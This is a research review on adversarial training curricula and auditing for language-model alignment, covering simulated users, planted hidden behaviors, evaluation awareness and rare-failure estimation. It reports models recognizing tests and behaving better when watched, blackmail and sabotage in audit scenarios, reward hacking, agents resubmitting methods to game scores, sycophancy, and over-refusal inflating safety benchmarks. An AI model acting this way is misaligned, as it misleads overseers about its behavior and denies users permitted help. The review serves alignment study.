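The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48%, while the other two flagged about 36% each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues report that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. In one case, a user asked the model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into youth slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal as being in the user's interest, whereas Claude read the rules as letting users have their own material rewritten.

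The researchers built these scenarios to force conflicts, so the rates don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. But an adversarial curriculum also searches for difficult scenarios, so it could find many of the same ones. How it treated them would depend on the scoring. If a pass/fail judge fails every answer to a conflict, the estimated regret is zero, but a graded judge whose scores vary may give the same conflict one of the highest estimates.

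Written rules can also be too coarse to show regret. When a user in danger asked how to make tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself while others offered nothing more, but the judges passed them all.

Conflicts can be harder to settle when a model acts for an organization. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) considers agents that work in regulated industries and are instructed to keep information confidential, even though reporting wrongdoing may serve the public interest. The company and the regulator may want opposite things, and the benchmark does not treat either confidentiality or reporting as the only correct choice.

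People can sometimes provide the missing standard. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people about whether an AI agent's messages revealed too much or left out something useful. The annotators agreed on which of two messages was better 78% of the time. Without these judgments, four recent language model judges from Google and OpenAI had an average kappa of 0.47 on what counted as a leak and 0.25 on what counted as an omission. When the judges saw people's comments on two other responses to the same scenario, the averages rose to 0.71 for leaks and 0.44 for omissions.

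The comments also improved training. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter model used them to judge a copy of itself during training, and the share of the copy's messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19% to 33%. Small models that judged without the comments made the trained models worse. But each scenario needed its own comments from at least two people, so a curriculum that generates new scenarios throughout training would soon need more comments than annotators could write.

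A developer could decide which scenarios need people's time by looking at how the judges' scores disagree. If one judge gives the same answer different scores on different tries, scoring it more times may be enough. If several judges are each consistent but disagree with one another, the rules may be unclear, and someone has to decide what the model should do before training on that scenario can help. This check would still miss a bias that all the judges share, like the one about former capitals.

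## Whether the failures a search finds are the ones users meet

A curriculum can train on the wrong scenarios even if its scoring is perfect. An adversary that writes its own users may make them behave unlike any real person, and the model then trains on failures that never occur outside the simulation. A search can also miss failures that real users meet every day, so the curriculum does not train them out.

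### Simulated users and real ones

The most direct check is to run the same chatbots with simulated and real users and compare how often they fail. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this for Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions, so that it learned to write the user's side of the conversation. They then trained it against a discriminator, a second model that estimates after each user message how likely the session is to be real. If pₜ is the estimate after message t, that message scores

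log( pₜ / (1 − pₜ) ) − log( pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁) )

A negative score means the message made the session look more artificial. The method samples eight alternatives to the lowest-scoring messages and uses DPO to make the most realistic one more likely. After each round, a new discriminator learns to detect the improved simulator.

The test used 14 versions of the chatbot, and GPT-5 flagged problems in their messages. The last column of the table shows how much the mix of problems differed from the mix with real users, so lower is better.

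| Simulated user | Correlation with real failure rates | Difference in kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on real sessions | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After one round against a discriminator | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Models that were only prompted to act as users were unrealistically compliant, and the chatbots failed far less often with them than with real people. Fine-tuning the simulated users brought the overall failure rate close to the rate with real people, but predictions of which chatbots would fail most improved only after the rounds of training against the discriminator.

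With 14 chatbots, a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.94, so the order of the rows is less certain than it looks. The simulated users had typical backgrounds, taken from real profiles. An adversary looks for the unusual users who cause the most failures, and the simulation may be least accurate for those users. A developer could use the discriminator to reject implausible users, but Zhu and colleagues tested their simulator only for evaluation, not for training.

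Errors in a simulated user matter more in long conversations, because each unrealistic message changes everything that follows. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on the damage:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

J is the model's average return with real or simulated users, H is the number of turns (counted from i = 0), and R_max is the largest reward for one turn. The term δᵢ measures how far the simulated user's behavior at turn i departs from a real user's. If δ is the same at every turn, going from 10 turns to 20 raises the limit from 55δ to 210δ. If a judge instead scores the conversation once, at the end, each turn's error counts once, and the limit grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

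Wang and colleagues also found that prompted simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the correct one. A model in training can exploit this by learning to satisfy an easy simulated user instead of solving the task. To address this, they first fine-tuned the simulator on real human conversations, and models trained with the tuned simulator did better.

The choice of simulator matters more for some weaknesses than for others. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) released 500 scenarios in which a simulated user puts pressure on a model over ten turns. A judge scores sycophancy and, separately, whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared without distorting it. A model could fail the second measure by correcting a flat-earther's physics while ignoring the humiliation the user has just described. The researchers reran 100 scenarios of each kind with three simulators,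 listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Model tested | Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Poor acknowledgment | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Poor acknowledgment | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
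| GLM 5.3 | Poor acknowledgment | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy rates barely changed across the three simulators, while failures to acknowledge the user rose steeply. The strongest simulator kept returning to the user's feelings, which made a detached answer a clearer failure. The stable sycophancy rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that the simulators behave like real users, since all three followed the same written plans and the study didn't compare them with real users.

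The rates also overstate how often people encounter sycophancy, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. An adversarial curriculum also selects scenarios that a model fails, so its failure rates don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

A single failed conversation is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves, even in the same scenario. When the researchers ran each scenario three times, only 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict every time, although the overall failure rates changed by just 3 to 5 percentage points. A curriculum that stores a scenario after one failure will therefore store many that the model usually handles well.

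### How many planted weaknesses an audit finds

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and count how many an audit finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with each of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

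An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. The audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, also had one extra tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
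| Chat, plus batches that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Making a model write the user's message can reveal a hidden behavior, possibly because the model reproduces the kind of user it saw in training. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found it by chatting, but when asked to write a user's message, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model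 had learned it. These results are for the models with the weaker training against confessing.

Petri's results depended on the situations it covered. The investigator found deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them, but it found a bias about animal welfare in 37 attempts with the transcripts and 60 without. Petri's default scenarios at the time mostly concerned opportunities for sabotage, and the investigator followed up on these instead of exploring on its own.

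Success also depended on how a model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like future models, and they note that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

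A curriculum's task is easier in one respect, because it needs a conversation in which the model behaves badly but not the cause. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which the investigator misread as sycophancy. A curriculum could still have trained on those conversations. But AuditBench doesn't penalize the wrong guesses among the ten, whereas a curriculum would use up training on them. Steering models toward honesty, for example, often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

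FIGS points to two other ways a search can miss failures. In 94% of the sycophantic conversations, the passage the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a search limited to single replies would miss most of them. A search will also miss any failure its judge doesn't score. For example, a judge that scored only sycophancy would have found only improvement when a system prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to put accuracy first. The model's sycophancy rate fell from 53.8% to 7.2%, but the rate at which it failed to acknowledge the user rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

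### Tests that the model recognizes

Even when the simulated user is realistic, the model may recognize the situation as a test. The UK AI Security Institute measured this evaluation awareness in four models released in 2025 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers used Petri to simulate each model working as a coding assistant inside Anthropic. They asked it to help with research on changing or monitoring AI models, sometimes including itself, and gave it chances to sabotage the work.

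The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and 26.5% when it didn't. For a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 17.1% and 12.7%. This measure doesn't capture suspicion that a model leaves unexpressed. For the prompted measure, researchers either show a model two transcripts and ask which is the test, or ask it after a conversation whether that conversation was a test.

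To find out what gives a test away, Souly and colleagues compared three sets of transcripts:

1. Real records of the institute's staff using the coding assistant Claude Code.
2. The same kinds of tasks, run again in the simulated environment.
3. The sabotage scenarios, in the simulated environment.

Models mostly could not tell real records from simulated versions of ordinary tasks. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so little about the environment looked artificial. The models recognized the sabotage scenarios as simulated much more easily, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes, so the main remaining clue was the task itself.

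Later versions of Petri are designed to remove the clues in the environment. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. It also rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail. Together, these changes lowered the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. Some models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that the models missed them. This could make a model look better than it is.

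In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured how often a judge, shown both an audit and a real transcript, mistook the audit for the real one. An undetectable audit would score 50%. In scenarios that tempted the model to cheat on a programming task, the score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about resisting a shutdown, it rose from near zero to only 19.3%, even after the scenario was rewritten.

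Anthropic then handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. With version 3.0, it announced an add-on called Dish, which runs the audited model inside the real software it is deployed in. According to Meridian Labs, the model receives the same system prompt and tool definitions as in production, so the auditor has less to invent.

If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, a curriculum will underestimate the problem. Suppose a model recognizes a scenario as a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well then, but misbehaves in half of the rest. The search would measure a failure rate of 5%, while users in the same situation would see 50%. A curriculum can also overestimate the problem if a model plays the villain in an obvious test, as Claude may have done in the blackmail scenarios, but behaves well in real use. The curriculum would then select a failure that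 users never meet, and training on it might mostly change how the model acts in tests.

The size of the distortion varies. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that suppressing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior and inducing it reduced that behavior. But Kissane and colleagues found that more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. So no standard correction could convert failure rates in tests into failure rates in use.

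A scenario that looks like a test can still show how a model behaves in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when users had made harmful requests. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same kind of task occurs in real use, it will raise the same suspicion there, so the test still represents it fairly. Their argument doesn't cover situations that models rarely or never face today, such as a real chance to sabotage safety research.

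### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some realistic failures, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, are so rare that a search almost never finds them. A fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations, but a tester would need to run about 300,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once.

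Checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Part of that increase may come from errors by the judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.

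Their method, importance sampling, estimates the rate with far fewer answers. It uses an unsafe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then corrects for the exaggeration. To make the copy, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference while it writes. They take k answers from the copy and calculate

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [ P_original(answer) / P_unsafe(answer) ] × h(answer)

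Here h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the answer's weight, which is the original model's probability of writing that exact answer divided by the unsafe copy's. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the copy once in ten, about 50 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's true rate.

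If the copy differed too much from the original, a few answers would get huge weights and make the estimate unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore either let the copy write the first part of an answer and the original write the rest, or blend the two models' predictions for each word. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. The advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

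The evidence is weaker for a fault as rare as 1 in 100,000, because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The judge's mistakes also matter more at such low rates. An ordinary safe answer has a weight of about 1, so wrongly flagging one in a sample of 500 would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate.

The unsafe copy may also fail differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If the copy was steered toward open flattery but the original's rare failure is a subtle omission, most samples will contain no omissions, and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally an omission will appear, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

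Even an accurate rate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, and the rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million, but for its worst rewording it was 19%. A developer therefore needs rates for many wordings. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose failure rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

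1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one wording in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 requests will include such a wording. Forecasts of this kind, based on 30% of the reworded requests, closely matched the results on the other 70%. But the random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, so this is weak evidence that such forecasts would hold for requests on new subjects.

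The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason first. For whole conversations, the method would need a simulated user, and the estimated rate would be only as realistic as that user.

### Choosing by frequency or by severity

Estimates of how likely each failure is let a curriculum compare rare failures with common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. For illustration, regret can be defined as the chance of failure multiplied by its severity, while total harm also accounts for how often users bring the situation up.

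| Scenario | Times per million conversations | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Regret | Total harm per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless business plan | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Child's medicine dose | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Contrived chance for blackmail | 0 | 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

A curriculum that selects by regret or learnability would focus almost entirely on blackmail. A curriculum that counts the failures it samples would always miss the medicine-dose failure, which does as much total harm as the flattery. Weighting scenarios by total harm corrects both mistakes if the developer knows how often each situation arises.

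That weighting would be wrong for situations that don't occur now but may become common, for example when companies give models more control over their systems. Minimax regret is meant for cases like this, where nobody knows how likely each situation is. A reasonable compromise is to weight everyday scenarios by total harm and reserve part of the training for severe but plausible situations whose frequency is unknown.

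Selecting the medicine question isn't enough to fix the failure, because the model's own answers will almost always be correct and give GRPO no training signal. A developer could instead take wrong doses from the unsafe copy, pair each with one of the model's usual correct answers, and train on the pairs with DPO. Angell and colleagues used the copy only for measurement, so it is unknown whether this training would make an already rare failure rarer.

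## Whether training on found failures changes the disposition

Even if a curriculum selects realistic scenarios and the judge scores them correctly, training may fix the model's behavior only in those scenarios. Two results appear to conflict. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations that resembled the blackmail test, the model did no better in a wider audit. But in Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, AI agents trained small models against public benchmarks of ten failures, and the models also improved on tests the agents had not optimized for.

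### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time. The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, Chen and colleagues picked an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve, along with three to five benchmarks that measure the failure in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguise harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording.

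Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

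The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

The agents had access to the names of the benchmarks they were optimizing for, but not to the test questions. Before each run, another model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training answers from the agent or any larger model. Most methods therefore trained the small models partly on their own answers. A later check of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, usually an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these was among the methods that Chen and colleagues report.

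For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods with Petri audits of one, three and five turns. They reduced the target behavior for almost every failure and conversation length, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

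Alongside these improvements, scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. These methods still passed the study's check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Higher benchmark scores didn't always mean better audit results. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited models trained with methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods had already achieved most of the benefit, so much of the later optimization may have gone into fitting details of the benchmarks.

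### Optimizing a single benchmark

In another experiment, a team of agents optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another prompt-injection benchmark, and the model got worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three other refusal benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

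Many of the rejected methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

These results suggest that a curriculum that draws all its scenarios from one template may improve behavior only on that template. The three jailbreak teams trained and scored 453 methods, but the winners still fitted only the benchmark their team had optimized for.

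### Larger models, with the audit as the target

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For a week, twelve agents optimized each model's score in a Petri audit of 548 conversations. The average harm score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one.

Much bigger improvements were possible, but they came with over-refusal, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections with the smaller model. The highest-scoring rejected version closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, while the best accepted version closed 16.7%.

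In one trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint, or saved version, of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some supervised alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual program. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and it brought the checkpoint to 65% on the Petri alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model.

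In these trials, however, the agents were optimizing the Petri score itself, so it was not a held-out test. The 65% result shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can greatly improve the behavior that an audit measures. It provides little evidence about behavior the audit doesn't cover, where the released model's much longer training may matter more.

### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is the variety of the targets. The single-benchmark experiments support it directly, because the improvement stopped carrying over when the agents had only one target. Claude's imitation honeypots also shared a single structure, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether varying it would have improved the audit.

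The answers may matter as much as the scenarios. Rewriting the answers in Claude's advice data accounted for most of the data's effect on honeypot results. But the small models improved without answers from any stronger model, so well-written answers don't fully explain the improvement. More than half of the agents' methods used matched pairs, such as the same situation with and without pressure from the user. These pairs may have taught the models to respond to the relevant difference instead of superficial cues.

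How the models learned from their answers also made a large difference. In an experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to certain kinds of training.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of answers from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Imitation of any permitted answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the word probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
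| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Each row is a single search, scored only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, so it is unclear whether the better training methods also generalize better. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had effects similar to imitation, so changing the training method alone might not have made training on the honeypots work.

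Model size is a weaker explanation. The methods also worked on models several times larger, though none of those held-out tests used a model like Claude. A small model with an obvious weakness may be easier to improve, but Claude had room to improve too, since the advice data raised its score on the same audit where the honeypot data had made no difference.

How much the audit differed from the training best explains both results. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, counted as different mechanisms, because a fix for one might not fix the other. Their Petri audits used newly generated situations but still tested for the behavior that the agents had trained against.

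Anthropic's audit is much broader. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, describes a later version of the audit with about 600 investigations and more than twenty measures, from flattery to sabotage. A model could stop resorting to blackmail altogether and still show little change in such an audit.

On this reading, training on failures can change a disposition such as deception under pressure, but fixing one disposition doesn't necessarily fix others. The joint runs offer some support, since 135 of the agents' 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model became more willing to give harmful help even when the agents were trying to reduce all ten harms. Auditing the models trained against sycophancy for deception, and vice versa, would test this directly.

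Distance from training probably doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had problems close to its training. Its scores were near perfect, but it may have learned to recognize the test.

### Whether the model learns to recognize tests

In tests for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model acted deceptively twice across about 52,000 prompts from the blackmail test and two similar ones. It was significantly more likely than earlier Claude models to consider whether it was being tested. The next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned this possibility so often that Anthropic decided not to publish its full results on these tests. In a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the company said it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations.

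Anthropic also found internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test. When researchers suppressed them, misaligned behavior increased moderately, so recognizing tests accounted for some of the good behavior.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios and other training data that it suspected of encouraging the model to recognize tests. An early version voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5, as Souly and colleagues also found, but the rate rose during training to a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind users' requests also taught it to consider testing as a motive. Replacing honeypots with lessons in careful reasoning may therefore not prevent a model from learning to recognize tests.

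However, suppressing the internal signals had less effect on Opus 4.5. Its behavior stayed the same in two of the three honeypot tests, and blackmail increased only slightly. In other audits, suppressing randomly chosen signals sometimes changed the scores by a similar amount. The experiments on the two models differed in detail, but they suggest that a model can talk about tests just as often while its behavior depends on them less.

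Research on open-weight models also finds that a model can recognize a test without its answers showing it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, it could distinguish test questions from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did show suspicion. The classifier may partly have detected the style of benchmark questions.

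Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo models through training. The internal distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer when the models learned from example conversations. In the larger model, the share of answers with some sign of suspicion rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after training on example conversations and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. These results show that a model can recognize tests without having been trained on honeypots, but they don't show how much an adversarial curriculum would add, because the models received only ordinary training.

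Researchers still disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier report from Apollo Research that inducing test awareness reduced covert harmful behavior, unless the effect varies widely between models and tests.

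The uncertainty also affects the automated researchers' results. In the joint runs, Chen and colleagues rejected versions whose outputs expressed more suspicion of being tested than the original model's. This precaution is sensible, but it would miss a model that had learned to recognize the audit without mentioning it in its outputs.

### When a model learns from its own answers

Once a search finds a failure, one easy way to get a better answer is to ask the model the same question without the pressure that caused it to fail. Training it to give that answer under pressure too is a form of consistency training, which encourages a model to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt. This needs no human-written answers, and Irpan and colleagues previously found that it reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks.

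*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 models with deliberately planted faults. The table shows the average change in misbehavior for the two methods that compare a plain prompt with a misleading version of it. One makes the model's answers to the two prompts match, and the other makes its internal activity match.

| Planted fault | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
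|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehavior from narrow training | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The results for reward hacking and broad misbehavior were consistent across runs. Sycophancy rose consistently only with the method that matched internal activity, but it fell in only a quarter of the runs across the five other methods.

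Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting behavior. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answer a plain question honestly. The models with planted sycophancy often flattered even without pressure, so consistency training taught them to flatter more reliably. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in versions that had only been pretrained but hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions.

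If the chatbot praises hopeless business plans only when the user sounds hopeful, its answer to a neutral question is a good target for consistency training. But if it praises every plan however the user asks, this training would strengthen the habit. Developers therefore need to check the neutral answer before they use it. The automated researchers also relied heavily on models' own answers, but their methods often filtered these first, and any method that failed to reduce sycophancy would have scored badly.

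Some methods use a score, such as the model's confidence, to choose among several of its answers for training. Africa and Mani prove that picking the top-scoring answer increases misbehavior if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and that the increase grows with the number of candidates. In their experiments, the scores were only weakly related to misbehavior in most cases, and training on a single unselected answer often reduced reward hacking as much as training on a selected one. They conclude that the change in the overall style of the training answers probably mattered more than the selection. Sycophancy was an exception, since it rose with some selection methods but not with unselected answers.

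Consistency training meant to fix one planted fault also made models more compliant with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests such compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The new average is still low, but a developer who measured only the planted fault would have missed the increase. Planted faults may also differ from those that arise naturally.

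### A comparison that would separate the approaches

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared the different rules for choosing scenarios. A fair comparison would start from copies of one model, give each the same training budget and vary only how the scenarios are chosen:

| Training set | How to choose the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Random | Draw them at random from a large generated pool |
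| High regret | Take those with the largest gap between the model's scores with and without the written principles in view |
| High learnability | Take those with the highest p(1 − p) |
| Principle-based | Write them from the principles, in situations unlike the known failures |

A comparison between selected and random scenarios has to count the computation used for selection. To choose 10,000 scenarios from a pool of 40,000 by sampling eight answers to each, the model must write 320,000 answers before training starts, while random selection requires none. The comparison should therefore report results both for equal numbers of training examples and for equal total computation.

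If only the principle-based scenarios came with rewritten answers, nobody could tell whether the scenarios or the answers had helped. Each training set should therefore come in two versions, one with the model's own filtered answers and one with answers rewritten to follow the principles, making eight conditions in total. As in the robot experiments, a further control with milder versions of the scenarios would show how much an easy start helps.

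Someone who has not seen the training scenarios should write the audit before training begins, and a judge that played no part in training should score it. The researchers should use it only once, because a test that helps them choose a method is no longer held out. To separate the explanations for the conflicting results, the audit should cover three distances from the training:

1. The same failure with new users and topics, such as flattery about a poem instead of a business plan.
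2. The same failure in a new setting, such as an agent that flatters its employer in a written report.
3. Different failures, such as the code sabotage and help with fraud that Lynch and colleagues found.

The evaluation should also include harmless requests, to catch over-refusal, and repeat some conversations while suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognizes a test. Suppressing random signals as a control would show how much of any change comes from the interference itself.

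Detecting small differences would require a large audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misbehavior from 10% to 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 independent conversations per condition. They would also need several training runs per condition, because a single run can do well or badly by chance. With five runs per condition, the design takes 40 runs, which is feasible for a small model but expensive for a large one.

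If training on high-regret scenarios worked better than training on random ones for the same failure but not for different failures, adversarial curricula would be useful for repairing known dispositions, but developers would still need to look for each one. If principle-based scenarios did better only when their answers had been rewritten, improving the answers would be more urgent. If random scenarios did equally well however far the test was from the trained failure, selecting scenarios would not be worth the effort.

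A final audit should come after a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through such training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior. Training that rewards only completing the task would be a harder test.
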